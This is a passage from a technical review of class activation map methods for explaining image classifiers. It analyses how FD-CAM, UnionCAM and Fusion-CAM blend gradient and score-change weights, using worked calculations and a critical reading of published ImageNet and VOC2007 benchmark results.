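But small weights alone are not a problem, because only the relative sizes of the weights within a map matter. Multiplying every weight by 150 would leave the rescaled map unchanged. The problem in the example is one very large change in the opposite direction, which occurs because the cat's probability has so much room to rise.

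The explanation also fits removal better than masking. Score-CAM's mask for the cat's face hides most of the dog. In the three-channel network, keeping only the cat's face gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.5 with no channels (own calculation). This change is large even though "cat" was very unlikely in the full picture, which may be why Wang and colleagues could separate a tiger cat from a bull mastiff when the cat had a probability of only 0.2%.

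Ablation-CAM counts a channel's strength twice, which can also make its maps worse at distinguishing classes, even with logits and without normalisation. Suppose the fur channel is three times as strong as before, with a value of 9 on the dog and 3 on the cat, and the cat-face channel has a value of 2 on the cat. The logit gradients for "cat" are proportional to 0.5 for fur and 3 for the cat's face, so the dog gets 4.5 and the cat 7.5. The removal effects are 3 for each channel, so weighting by them gives the dog 27 and the cat 15 (own calculation). The peak moves to the dog, which would count as a miss in the pointing game.

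In a real network with 1,000 classes, removing the evidence for one dog breed may benefit another breed instead of the cat, which would make the large negative value much smaller. Channels in VGG16 also rarely correspond to a single clear feature such as a cat's face. The example shows that these effects can occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

### Logit or probability

The choice of score matters for gradients as well. Differentiating the probability subtracts the other classes' gradients, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* extends this result to whole Grad-CAM maps. Before ReLU, with E_c as the logit map for class c and p_c as its probability, the map is

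E_c(probability) = p_c Σ_(j≠c) p_j (E_c − E_j)

If the logit map for "cat" also marks the dog, subtracting the map for "dog" can remove the mistake. In the paper's ResNet-18 example, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog, but the probability map did not.

Softmax also helped Wang and colleagues' Score-CAM maps separate a dog from a cat. This is consistent with the results from the three-channel network. Probabilities did worst there when the weights went through the min-max step, but without that step, which Score-CAM also leaves out, the falls in probability separated the classes perfectly.

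Probabilities, by contrast, fail when the network is almost certain of class c, because every competitor's p_j is then close to zero, and so is the whole sum. In another example from the paper, a ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10^−15, and the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. Rescaling could in principle restore a faint map, but single precision rounds such a probability to 1, which probably destroys part of the information (own calculation).

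The logit also has a weakness, which *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes. Adding the same number to a channel's weight for every class raises all the logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but it makes the channel brighter in every logit map. In the three-channel network, adding 3 to both fur weights gives logits of 15 and 10, and the cat's probability is still 0.0067. Fur now has a weight of 3.5 for "cat", more than the cat's face has. With three quarters of the fur on the dog, the dog becomes the brightest part of the "cat" map (own calculation). Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for every photograph and still have different logit maps.

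In practice the problem may be milder than the algebra suggests. Under the usual training loss, the updates to a channel's last-layer weights sum to zero across all classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change their average. Weight decay, which is often added to shrink all weights slightly at every step, pulls this average towards zero (own calculation). A large common offset is therefore unlikely in a normally trained classifier. But a channel that detects fur can still have high weights for both dogs and cats if its weights for cars and buildings are negative.

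Oh and Noh address this problem by adding a second classification head that scores each class independently. On photographs of 200 bird species, it lowered Grad-CAM's average drop with a ResNet-50 from 46.38% to 19.07%. This improvement is much larger than the differences between the five gradient-based methods they tested, whose average drops ranged from 43.15% to 46.38% without the new head. However, their method also discards negative weights, which tends to broaden the maps, and the new head is not the classifier whose decision the user wanted to understand.

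*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that gradient methods differ in whether they use scores from before or after softmax, and that Integrated Gradients has to use scores after softmax to stay independent of the model's internal structure. Insertion and deletion usually track the probability, so they may give a poor result to a Grad-CAM map that correctly describes the logit. A fair comparison of gradients with score changes would use the same score for both.

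### The trade-off in published baselines

If gradient weights separate classes better and score-change weights are more faithful, tests of the unblended methods should show this. The FD-CAM paper measured both properties with VGG16, using the overall score on 2,000 ImageNet images and pointing-game accuracy on the VOC2007 validation set.

| Method | Weights | Overall score | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
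| Grad-CAM | gradients | 0.4240 | 81.20% |
| Grad-CAM++ | gradients | 0.4233 | 81.91% |
| XGrad-CAM | gradients | 0.4392 | 80.72% |
| Layer-CAM | gradients, cell by cell | 0.4368 | 81.77% |
| Score-CAM | score changes | 0.4363 | 78.46% |
| Ablation-CAM | score changes | 0.4489 | 58.19% |

The pointing game supports the claim, since all four gradient methods beat both score-change methods. But Score-CAM is only 2 to 4 points behind them, while Ablation-CAM is 20 points behind Score-CAM. One cause of the second gap could be that Ablation-CAM counts the strength twice, though nobody seems to have tested this. The paper gives no result for guessing the centre of the image, so it is hard to tell how poor 58.19% is. It also pools all images and classes into one accuracy instead of averaging over classes, so common classes have more influence.

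The overall scores support the claim less well. Ablation-CAM scores highest, but XGrad-CAM is second, and Layer-CAM ties with Score-CAM. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.71, so methods that do well on one test tend to do worse on the other. But with only six methods, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 14% of the time (own calculation).

The Fusion-CAM paper, by Dekdegue and colleagues, reports baselines for a ResNet-50 on six image datasets, four of which contain plant leaves. It gives overall scores as percentages.

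| Method | Overall score, ImageNet | Overall score, VOC2007 | Average drop, ImageNet | Average drop, VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 42.96 | 47.07 | 26.32% | 10.97% |
| XGrad-CAM | 46.18 | 49.89 | 22.53% | 4.47% |
| Score-CAM | 43.77 | 55.71 | 20.13% | 2.97% |

On ImageNet, XGrad-CAM has the better overall score but Score-CAM has the lower average drop, so which method appears more faithful depends on the test. On VOC2007, Score-CAM does better on both measures. Across all six datasets, each method has the better overall score on three, but Score-CAM has the lower average drop on all six. This is consistent with average drop favouring the broader maps that Score-CAM tends to produce.

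Score-CAM has a higher overall score than plain Grad-CAM on all six collections, although its lead on ImageNet is less than one point. Its advantage in average drop also depends on the network. On ImageNet, this advantage is 0.9 points with VGG16, 6.2 with ResNet-50 and 17.0 with MobileNet, a small network designed for phones.

In the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so XGrad-CAM as Taimeskhanov and colleagues define it should produce the same maps as Grad-CAM (own calculation). Oh and Noh's results for the two methods on this network agree to the second decimal place. In Dekdegue and colleagues' results, the two methods' overall scores on ImageNet differ by 3.2 points, which suggests a different layer or some other difference between the implementations. Score-CAM's 43.77 lies between those two scores, so on this network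 the choice of gradient implementation alone can change which kind of weight looks more faithful.

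## FD-CAM, a blend of weights channel by channel

In Li and colleagues' tests of the unblended methods, Ablation-CAM had the highest overall score and by far the worst pointing accuracy. FD-CAM, which they proposed in 2022, is meant to keep the high score without the poor accuracy. It calculates a gradient weight and a score-change weight for each channel and combines the two before adding up the channels. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

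The gradient weight is conventional, but the score-change weight is new. Li and colleagues switch channels on and off in groups instead of one at a time. They measure how much the score falls without a group and what the score is with only that group on.

### Why one channel at a time is not enough

Removing a single channel reveals nothing if another channel can stand in for it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes

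f(x, y) = min(1, x + y)

At x = y = 1, the inputs add up to 2, but the output is capped at 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1. The gradient is also zero, because a tiny change in either input still leaves the sum above 1.

This is a problem for hybrid methods in general, because they rely on one kind of weight capturing what the other misses. Here both weights are zero, so no blend of them can recover the importance of x and y. Removing both inputs together reveals it, because the output falls from 1 to 0 (own calculation). DeepLIFT solves the same problem without testing combinations of inputs. With both reference values at 0, it credits x and y with 0.5 each (own calculation).

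### The grouped score change

The score-change weight for class c takes six steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the channels of the chosen layer.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of channels.
3. For each channel k, form a group G_k from the 5% of channels most similar to it. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, this is about 26 of 512.
4. Set every channel in G_k to zero, run the remaining layers, and record how far the class score falls.
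5. Set every channel outside G_k to zero instead, and record the class score that the group reaches alone.
6. Average the two results.

With y^c as the score for the full set of channels, the result is

s_k = ½ [ y^c − y^c(without G_k) ] + ½ y^c(only G_k)

Cosine similarity treats each channel as one long list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists cell by cell, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists:

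sim(k, l) = Σ_(i,j) A^k_(i,j) A^l_(i,j) / ( ‖A^k‖ ‖A^l‖ )

where ‖A^k‖ is the square root of the sum of the channel's squared values. After a ReLU no value is negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the channels are never active in the same cell. Strength makes no difference, so a channel with the values 0, 1, 2, 0 and another with 0, 10, 20, 0 have a similarity of 1 (own calculation).

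Two channels are therefore similar if they are active in the same places in this picture, even if they respond to different patterns. On a close-up of a cat, channels for whiskers, ears and nose may all land in one group. The group might also include a channel that responds to something typical of foxes and lowers the "cat" logit. Suppose a group consists of a whisker channel that adds 3 points to that logit and a fox channel that subtracts 2. Removing both lowers the logit by 1 point, and keeping only those two gives 1 point, so each gets a score of 1 although they have opposite effects (own calculation). Score-CAM can also fail to distinguish channels that are active in the same places but have opposite effects.

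Here the gradient is positive for the whiskers and negative for the fox pattern, so a weight that also uses the gradient can tell the channels apart. This is perhaps the clearest example of how the gradient-based and perturbation-based weights in FD-CAM complement each other.

Grouping doesn't reduce the computation, because every channel has its own group and the groups overlap. VGG16 therefore needs 512 runs with a group off and another 512 with only a group on. Ablation-CAM++, by contrast, clusters activation maps to improve efficiency, according to *UnionCAM* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

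The 1,024 runs together take about as much computation as eight full passes, while Score-CAM needs 514 (own calculation). They can all start after the last convolutional layer, so each run in VGG16 needs about 124 million multiplications, compared with about 15.5 billion for a full pass. A program that reran the whole network each time would lose this advantage.

### What the average measures

Averaging the two measurements is justified in the earlier example of two whisker channels because it gives each channel its Shapley value. The effects of removing one channel and of keeping only that channel average 1.5, whether either channel is enough on its own or both are necessary.

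The match is exact because two players can arrive in only two orders. The group arrives first in one, which corresponds to keeping only that group, and last in the other, which corresponds to removing it. FD-CAM's score is therefore the group's Shapley value in a game against all the other channels taken together (own calculation). A strict Shapley value would also subtract the score with every channel off, but that number is the same for all groups, so leaving it out changes nothing after min-max normalisation.

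Applied to min(1, x + y), the procedure gives this (own calculation):

| Switching | Loss when off | Output when alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x and y as a group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, switching on x alone already shows that it can produce the output, so the switch-on score detects redundancy even without groups. Grouping adds the half of the effect that switching off a single input misses. The switch-on score and grouping, the two changes to Ablation-CAM, therefore partly solve the same problem.

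Neither is a complete solution. If 40 similar channels can each produce the effect alone, removing 26 leaves 14, so the score doesn't fall (own calculation). Turning off 95% of the channels also puts the network in a state that ordinary photographs probably never produce, and the fully connected layers learned from them.

Li and colleagues assign the whole effect of a group to the channel around which they formed it. A channel that contributes nothing but is active in the same place as the whisker channels therefore receives much of their score. This in effect smooths the scores across channels with similar patterns, which may reduce noise but also makes each score less specific to its channel.

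### The formula for the blend

FD-CAM applies min-max normalisation to the gradient weights and the score changes separately. With a_k as the normalised gradient weight and s_k now standing for the normalised score change, the final weight is

w_k = a_k · exp(s_k) − 0.5

FD-CAM uses these weights in the usual weighted sum of the channels. The table compares the result with two simpler blends for several pairs of values (own calculation).

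| a | s | Product a·s | a·exp(s) | a·exp(s) − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

In the plain product, a zero in either column removes the channel. The exponential treats the two columns unequally. As s goes from 0 to 1, exp(s) goes from 1 to 2.72, so the score change multiplies the gradient's contribution by at most 2.72. The gradient weight has no such limit, and a channel with a = 0 gets −0.5 whatever its score change. FD-CAM is therefore closer to a corrected Grad-CAM than to an equal mixture.

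A channel's weight is positive only if its gradient weight a exceeds 0.5·exp(−s). This threshold is 0.5 when s is 0, 0.30 when s is 0.5 and 0.18 when s is 1 (own calculation). The sign depends on score changes only for channels with gradient weights between 0.18 and 0.5. The weight is always positive above that range and negative below it.

This causes a problem in the example that motivated the groups. In min(1, x + y), group removal gives both inputs a large score change, but their gradients are still zero. If zero is the lowest gradient in the layer, both channels have a = 0 and receive the lowest possible weight, −0.5, despite the large score change.

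The result is different if other channels have negative gradients, because min-max normalisation assigns 0 to the lowest gradient and not to a gradient of zero. Suppose the gradients in a layer run from −2 to 3. A channel with zero gradient then has a = 0.4, and with s = 1 its weight is 0.59. Whether the formula preserves a channel's group-switching result can thus depend on the gradient of an unrelated channel (own calculation).

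The sign of a weight also no longer reliably shows whether a channel raises or lowers the class score. In the same layer, a channel with a gradient of −1 has a = 0.2. With s = 1, its weight is 0.04, which is positive even though increasing the channel lowers the class score. A channel that supports the class can also receive a negative weight because other channels support the class much more.

### What subtracting 0.5 does

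The constant in the formula comes from neither gradients nor score changes. Taking it out of the sum shows its effect on the map (own calculation):

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k a_k exp(s_k) A^k − 0.5 Σ_k A^k )

The second sum adds all the channels without weights, so it is the same for every class. It is high wherever the layer is very active. FD-CAM subtracts half of it from the class-specific sum and keeps only the places where the result is positive. This removes objects that activate many channels, few of which matter for the class.

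This is a sensible way to make maps for different classes less alike, but the threshold of 0.5 is hard to interpret. If the gradients in a layer are spread evenly around zero, a channel with no gradient has a = 0.5, and even a small score change makes its weight positive. If all gradients are positive, many useful channels may fall below the threshold. The severity of the correction therefore varies from picture to picture.

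The three-channel network from the previous section shows how much work the offset can do. There, normalised falls in probability made the dog as bright as the cat in the "cat" map. With only three channels, each forms its own group. Using switch-off alone, again scored by probability, FD-CAM gives these weights (own calculation):

| Channel | a | s | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
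| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 2.22 |
| Fur | 0.17 | 0.993 | −0.05 |

Adding the switch-on score lowers the s of fur from 0.993 to 0.76, because fur alone makes the network's output about equal for the two animals, while the cat's face alone makes "cat" almost certain. The weight of fur falls to −0.14, so fur counts slightly against "cat". The dog has three quarters of the fur and therefore disappears from the map.

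In this network, the blend's apparent success comes from the gradients and the constant offset, and the score changes contribute almost nothing. Without the offset, a·exp(s) leaves the dog at 23% of the cat's brightness, exactly as gradient weights alone do. Subtracting the offset from the gradient weights alone gives weights of −0.50, 0.50 and −0.33, and the dog also disappears (own calculation).

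The score changes matter more when gradients are misleading. Two channels can both have a = 0.4 even though one really affects the score and the other has a steep slope at the current image but little effect when removed. If s = 1 for the first and s = 0 for the second, their weights are 0.59 and −0.10 (own calculation), whereas gradient weights with the same offset would both be −0.10. The usefulness of the blend depends on how often real networks contain such pairs, so it has to be judged from the tests.

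The formula also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. Li and colleagues describe changes in the "class prediction score", which could mean either. In the three-channel network, the choice changes the "cat" map only modestly. With logits, fur has s = 0.33 and a weight of −0.27, so the map still excludes the dog (own calculation). Since min-max normalisation can badly distort changes in probability, this small effect is one reason to let the gradient dominate.

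### Results on ImageNet and VOC2007

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness with VGG16 on 2,000 ImageNet images, removing or restoring 3.6% of the image's area at each step. FD-CAM reached an insertion area of 0.5534 and a deletion area of 0.1001, which gives an overall score of 0.4533. Its pointing game accuracy on the VOC2007 validation set was 83.70%. The table shows its lead over the six unblended methods they ran on both tests (own calculation).

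| Compared with | Lead in overall score | Lead in pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0293 | 2.50 points |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0300 | 1.79 points |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.0141 | 2.98 points |
| Layer-CAM | 0.0165 | 1.93 points |
| Score-CAM | 0.0170 | 5.24 points |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0044 | 25.51 points |

FD-CAM leads in every row, and none of the six methods comes close to it on both tests. The last row is the best evidence that the blend does what Li and colleagues intended, because FD-CAM matches the overall score of Ablation-CAM while locating objects about as well as the gradient methods do.

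FD-CAM's leads are less impressive when each test is considered separately. Group-CAM, which was not in the pointing game, does better than FD-CAM on deletion, with an area of 0.0921. FD-CAM leads overall only because of its insertion score. Since the two tests favour maps of different breadth, an overall lead of about 0.005 over Group-CAM is weak evidence of which map is more faithful.

Li and colleagues give no error bars. With 2,000 images, the lead of 0.0044 over Ablation-CAM would reach two standard errors only if the per-image difference between the two methods had a standard deviation below about 0.10 (own calculation). That is possible because both methods ran on the same images, but the averages cannot confirm it. It is safer to treat the two as tied on faithfulness.

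The pointing results are somewhat firmer. The VOC2007 validation set contains 2,510 images with at least one class each, so the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is at most about 0.7 points if the results are independent (own calculation). FD-CAM's lead of 1.79 points over Grad-CAM++ is probably more than noise, but not by much. Its gap to Ablation-CAM is much larger than sampling error could explain.

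The classes in VOC don't correspond neatly to those of a standard VGG16, which chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes. VOC has only 20. ImageNet divides "dog" into more than 100 breeds and has no general class for "person", which is common in VOC. To run the pointing game, a researcher can train a new output layer for the VOC classes, but the classifier then differs from the one in the faithfulness test. The alternative is to choose ImageNet classes to represent each VOC class, which makes the accuracy depend on which breed's map is used for "dog". Either way, the accuracy of 83.70% is hard to compare with pointing scores from other papers, although the methods can still be compared fairly with each other if all of them used the same setup.

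Li and colleagues also show maps for individual classes in pictures with several animals, including dogs, cats, cows and sheep, and judge FD-CAM's the most distinct. Selected pictures can illustrate the pointing result but add little evidence for it.

### Taking the method apart

Li and colleagues removed parts of FD-CAM to see how each affected faithfulness. The results below come from two sets of tests, one on the channel switching and one on the formula.

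| Version | Insertion | Deletion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FD-CAM | 0.5534 | 0.1001 | 0.4533 |
| Product a·s, no offset | 0.5465 | 0.1048 | 0.4417 |
| a·exp(s), no offset | 0.5437 | 0.1044 | 0.4393 |
| Groups, switch-off only | 0.5396 | 0.1020 | 0.4376 |
| Single channels, switch-off only | 0.5260 | 0.1084 | 0.4176 |

Every part raises the overall score. Starting from the bottom row, grouping adds 0.0200 and the switch-on measurement adds another 0.0157. The offset adds 0.0140, the difference between the exponential's scores with and without it (own calculation).

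Without the offset, both blends fall below the 0.4489 that Ablation-CAM achieved alone. The exponential is also slightly worse than the simple product, so there is no sign that it helps without the offset. Li and colleagues did not test a product with an offset, which might have done as well or better. The advantage over the best unblended method therefore depends on a constant that contains no information about the network.

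The paper does not test how much the constant achieves on its own, though this would be easy to do by subtracting 0.5 from the normalised weights of Grad-CAM or Ablation-CAM. If either method then scored close to 0.4533, most of the gain would have nothing to do with combining two kinds of weight. The calculation for the three-channel network suggests that the constant could matter a lot.

The bottom row is even more puzzling. Li and colleagues write that FD-CAM without groups and with only switch-off reduces to a formulation similar to Ablation-CAM. But this version scores 0.4176 while Ablation-CAM scores 0.4489, a difference of 0.0313, which is seven times FD-CAM's final lead. If this version still includes the gradient weights, then blending them with ordinary removal effects produced a lower score than using either alone, since Grad-CAM scored 0.4240. If it leaves them out, a change in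 how the weights are scaled must have lowered the score by more than FD-CAM's final lead.

On the first of these readings, the blend made the results worse, and grouping and the switch-on score first had to make up for that. An obvious next test would be to use the grouped score changes without gradients. They might reach 0.45 or more by themselves, in which case the gradient would contribute nothing to faithfulness.

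It is also unclear why grouping helps, since Jung and Oh's results suggest that interactions between channels hardly distort Ablation-CAM's weights on this network and dataset. Grouping may help more by smoothing the scores over channels that are active in the same places than by detecting hidden redundancy, as in min(1, x + y).

Li and colleagues tested all the versions in the table only for faithfulness. They didn't repeat the pointing game with a part removed, so their results don't isolate what the gradient contributes to class discriminability, which is the main reason for including it. Most of the 83.70% probably comes from the gradient weights, because the formula lets the score changes adjust them only within narrow limits. Grad-CAM alone reached 81.20%. The other 2.5 points could come from the score changes, the offset, or both.

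### What others have made of it

Independent evidence on FD-CAM is hard to find, even though Li and colleagues released their code. Hu and colleagues cite it in 2024 as a method that draws on the strengths of both kinds of weight, but they do not test whether it does. Dekdegue and colleagues used UnionCAM as the example of an earlier combined method in their 2026 comparison and did not include FD-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues have a category for hybrids in their classification of the field, but they do not list FD-CAM among the representative methods.

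Without a direct replication, results for the unblended methods give some idea of how stable such rankings are. Li and colleagues found Group-CAM ahead of Score-CAM by about 0.012 in overall score. *Abs-CAM* (2022), which proposes another way of using gradients, reports insertion areas of 0.4930 for Group-CAM and 0.4929 for Score-CAM, and deletion areas of 0.1108 and 0.1099. These figures put Score-CAM ahead by 0.0008 in overall score (own calculation).

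The comparison by Dekdegue and colleagues produced a third result. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Group-CAM's overall score was 47.62%, 3.85 points above Score-CAM's. On VOC2007 it was 50.36%, 5.35 points below Score-CAM's (own calculation). These results don't contradict each other, because the networks and procedures differ. But changing only the dataset moved the gap between Group-CAM and Score-CAM by more than nine points, while FD-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM was less than half a point on the same scale. Results from one network and one set of 2,000 images are not enough to predict whether that lead would hold elsewhere.

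The pointing advantage over Ablation-CAM is large enough that at least part of it would probably survive. But a user may not need FD-CAM to get it, since every gradient method in the test has nearly the same accuracy and takes one forward and one backward pass. Li and colleagues describe the formula as only one possible solution and suggest learning the combination from data instead of fixing it by hand.

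## UnionCAM and Fusion-CAM, blends of finished heat maps

FD-CAM merges its two kinds of weight channel by channel, before it produces a heat map. Increment-CAM, UnionCAM and Fusion-CAM first produce two heat maps, one with gradient weights and one with score-change weights, and then merge them. The two component methods are easy to replace because the merging step uses only their finished maps.

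Merging later doesn't always change the result. If both maps use the same channels, adding them gives

β₁ Σ_k u_k A^k + β₂ Σ_k v_k A^k = Σ_k (β₁u_k + β₂v_k) A^k

where u_k are the gradient weights, v_k the score-change weights, and β₁ and β₂ set the share of each map. The sum of two maps is a single class activation map with blended weights (own calculation). Only the steps in between, such as ReLU, rescaling and thresholds, make it different. Multiplying the maps or taking the larger value at each pixel is another matter, because the result can follow one map on the cat and the other on the sofa.

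None of these rules removes an error that both maps share, because where both values are positive, their sum, product and maximum are positive too. In tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both highlighted a part of the image that the network could not use.

### Multiplying two maps

Niaz, Soomro and colleagues published Increment-CAM in IEEE Access in 2024. According to Dekdegue and colleagues, it applies Score-CAM to the output of Grad-CAM to produce a second heat map, then multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in both maps, so noise that appears in just one mostly disappears.

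Multiplying the maps can also remove real evidence. Dekdegue and colleagues object that a value near zero in either map erases the region, regardless of the other map. For example, a pixel with 0.9 in one map and 0.02 in the other ends up at 0.018. Grad-CAM maps also contain many exact zeros, because ReLU sets every negative total to zero, and multiplying by a second map cannot restore those pixels (own calculation).

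Gradients can miss saturated channels, which is one reason to measure score changes as well. If Grad-CAM leaves a region blank because of this and Score-CAM highlights it, multiplying the two maps leaves the region blank, and the hybrid loses Score-CAM's correction.

Multiplication also darkens pixels where the maps agree on a value between 0 and 1. Two values of 0.5 give 0.25, while two values of 1 still give 1, so the highlighted area shrinks. Taking the square root of the product would restore the 0.5 but not the erased regions (own calculation).

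### UnionCAM

UnionCAM, which Hu and colleagues published in November 2024, adds the maps instead. It takes six steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the class score for every cell of every channel, and set the lowest 10% of the gradients in each channel to zero.
2. Multiply the remaining positive gradients by the channel values, cell by cell, and add up the channels. This gives the gradient map D.
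3. Make a second map, R, in the manner of Score-CAM.
4. Mask the image with each map in turn, record the class score, and subtract the score of a black image.
5. Add the maps, using these two results as weights.
6. Mask the image with the sum and score it in the same way. Keep the sum if it scores higher than R did, and otherwise keep R.

With I as the image and I_b as the black image, steps 4 and 5 are

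β_D = f^c(D ⊙ I) − f^c(I_b)

β_R = f^c(R ⊙ I) − f^c(I_b)

U = β_D D + β_R R

If the network gives "cat" a score of 0.61 for the image masked by D, 0.41 for the image masked by R and 0.01 for the black image, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

Hu and colleagues justify the first step by arguing that cells with small gradients are probably background. But the ReLU in step 2 discards negative gradients anyway, so the threshold makes no difference in a channel where at least a tenth of the gradients are negative. In the other channels of VGG16's last convolutional layer, the threshold removes at most about 20 of 196 cells (own calculation).

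A coefficient in the second step may matter more. As printed, it divides each positive gradient by the sum of all positive gradients in its channel, so the weights within every channel add up to 1. A channel with gradients of 0.001 then counts as much as one with gradients of 1 (own calculation), which would discard most of the information about which channels matter for the class. The formula could be a misprint, since the coefficient is called an average in the text.

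Hu and colleagues measured how much the steps contribute, using VGG16 and ImageNet images. Score-CAM had an average drop of 56.11%. Adding the two maps without weights or a threshold, but with the choice in step 6, lowered it to 45.21%. The threshold alone lowered it by another 0.57 percentage points, the weights alone by 1.50, and both together by 2.06, to 43.15%. Most of the improvement over Score-CAM thus comes from adding the maps and from the choice in step 6.

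UnionCAM's final step can choose R or the sum of the two maps, but never the gradient map D alone. If D scored 0.6, R 0.4 and the summed map 0.35, UnionCAM would return R, although D did best by the method's own criterion (own calculation). According to the paper's introduction, this step also takes spatial consistency into account, but the formula compares only the two class scores.

### Fusion-CAM's pixel rule

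Dekdegue and colleagues criticise this all-or-nothing choice because it discards valid parts of the rejected map. Their method, Fusion-CAM, appeared in March 2026. It begins much like UnionCAM, but it uses an ordinary Grad-CAM map and applies the 10% threshold to that map's pixels instead of to the gradients. It then weights and adds the maps as UnionCAM does.

In place of the choice, Fusion-CAM blends the sum U with the Score-CAM map R. It scores U by masking the image once more, which gives a weight β_U, and forms

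L1 = β_U U  and  L2 = β_R R

At each pixel it then calculates a similarity S and the final value F:

S = 1 − |L1 − L2|

F = S · max(L1, L2) + (1 − S) · (L1 + L2)/2

The result is close to the larger value where the two maps are similar and close to their mean where they differ strongly. Dekdegue and colleagues say that this reinforces activations on which the maps agree and softens conflicts.

The algebra doesn't support that description. Let d be the difference |L1 − L2|. The larger value is the mean plus d/2, so

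F = mean + d(1 − d)/2

The second term is the boost a pixel receives over the mean. It is zero when the maps agree completely, peaks at 0.125 when d = 0.5, and returns to zero at d = 1. The table applies the rule to five pairs of values, each with a mean of 0.5, and includes the product for comparison (own calculation).

| L1 | L2 | Difference d | Product | Fusion-CAM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
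| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.580 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.580 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 |

A pixel on which the maps agree perfectly ends up darker than one on which they differ by 0.5, and no brighter than one on which they contradict each other completely. Because only relative brightness matters in a heat map, the rule favors pixels on which the maps disagree moderately.

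It also never lowers a pixel below the mean, however much the maps disagree. Where the maps agree, their mean and maximum are the same, so blending the two cannot raise the pixel. A rule that favours agreement therefore has to lower pixels where the maps disagree. For instance, blending the mean with the smaller value would give the mean minus d²/2, which leaves pixels unchanged where the maps agree and reduces the last row of the table to zero (own calculation).

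Another way to write Fusion-CAM's rule is

F = max(L1, L2) − d²/2

The second term is small when the two maps differ slightly or moderately, so Fusion-CAM essentially takes their maximum and lowers it where they differ a lot (own calculation). The maximum marks everything that either map marks, which suits the aim of covering the whole object and also produces broad maps.

### What counts as agreement

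The two maps in the rule are not the original two. L1 already contains the Score-CAM map, because U is a weighted sum of both. Inserting the definitions gives

L1 − L2 = β_U β_D D − (1 − β_U) β_R R

If the network recognises the class almost perfectly in the image masked by U, β_U is close to 1 and the last term nearly vanishes. The difference is then about β_D D, the brightness of the gradient map. The rule therefore treats a pixel as a conflict wherever the gradient map is bright, whether or not Score-CAM also marks it.

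The next table uses β_D = 0.7, β_R = 0.8 and β_U = 0.9. The last two columns show each result divided by the highest value, as a display program would scale it (own calculation).

| Gradient map D | Score-CAM map R | L1 | L2 | Similarity S | Fusion-CAM, rescaled | Weighted sum U, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
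| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The similarity is 0.45 where both original maps peak and 0.92 where one peaks and the other is blank. The final map still gives its highest value to the pixel where both peak, but this is because of the addition in the earlier step. In this example, the similarity rule mainly shifts the balance from the gradient map towards Score-CAM.

Rescaling U to a maximum of 1 before the comparison would largely fix the measure, giving similarities of 0.90 and 0.68 in the first two rows. Dekdegue and colleagues don't describe this step, though their code may include it.

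### Results on ImageNet

Dekdegue and colleagues tested Fusion-CAM with a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images. The plain sum in the table adds the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps without weights or a threshold. Overall scores are percentages.

| Method | Average drop | Average increase | Overall score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32% | 30.15% | 42.96 | 0.028 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13% | 32.85% | 43.77 | 4.036 |
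| Group-CAM | 19.29% | 32.25% | 47.62 | 0.498 |
| Plain sum | 17.96% | 36.75% | | |
| UnionCAM | 16.34% | 38.00% | 44.61 | 5.848 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25% | 42.25% | 47.86 | 4.219 |

Fusion-CAM leads in all three measures of quality. Its average drop is half that of Grad-CAM and about a third lower than Score-CAM's.

In tests with parts of the method switched off, adding the two maps accounts for 2.17 of the 6.88 points between Score-CAM and Fusion-CAM, weighting them for 2.70, the similarity rule for 1.53 and the threshold for 0.48 (own calculation). The similarity rule is the main novelty over UnionCAM, but adding and weighting the maps each contribute more.

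Even a plain sum of two maps can lower the average drop by being broader than either map. For example, one map might have the values 1 on a cat's ear and 0.2 on its body, and another 0.4 and 1. Their means are 0.6 and 0.7. The sum, rescaled to a maximum of 1, has the values 1 and 0.86 and a mean of 0.93 (own calculation), so it lets through more of the image than either original. Dekdegue and colleagues don't report the average brightness of their maps, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from this added breadth.

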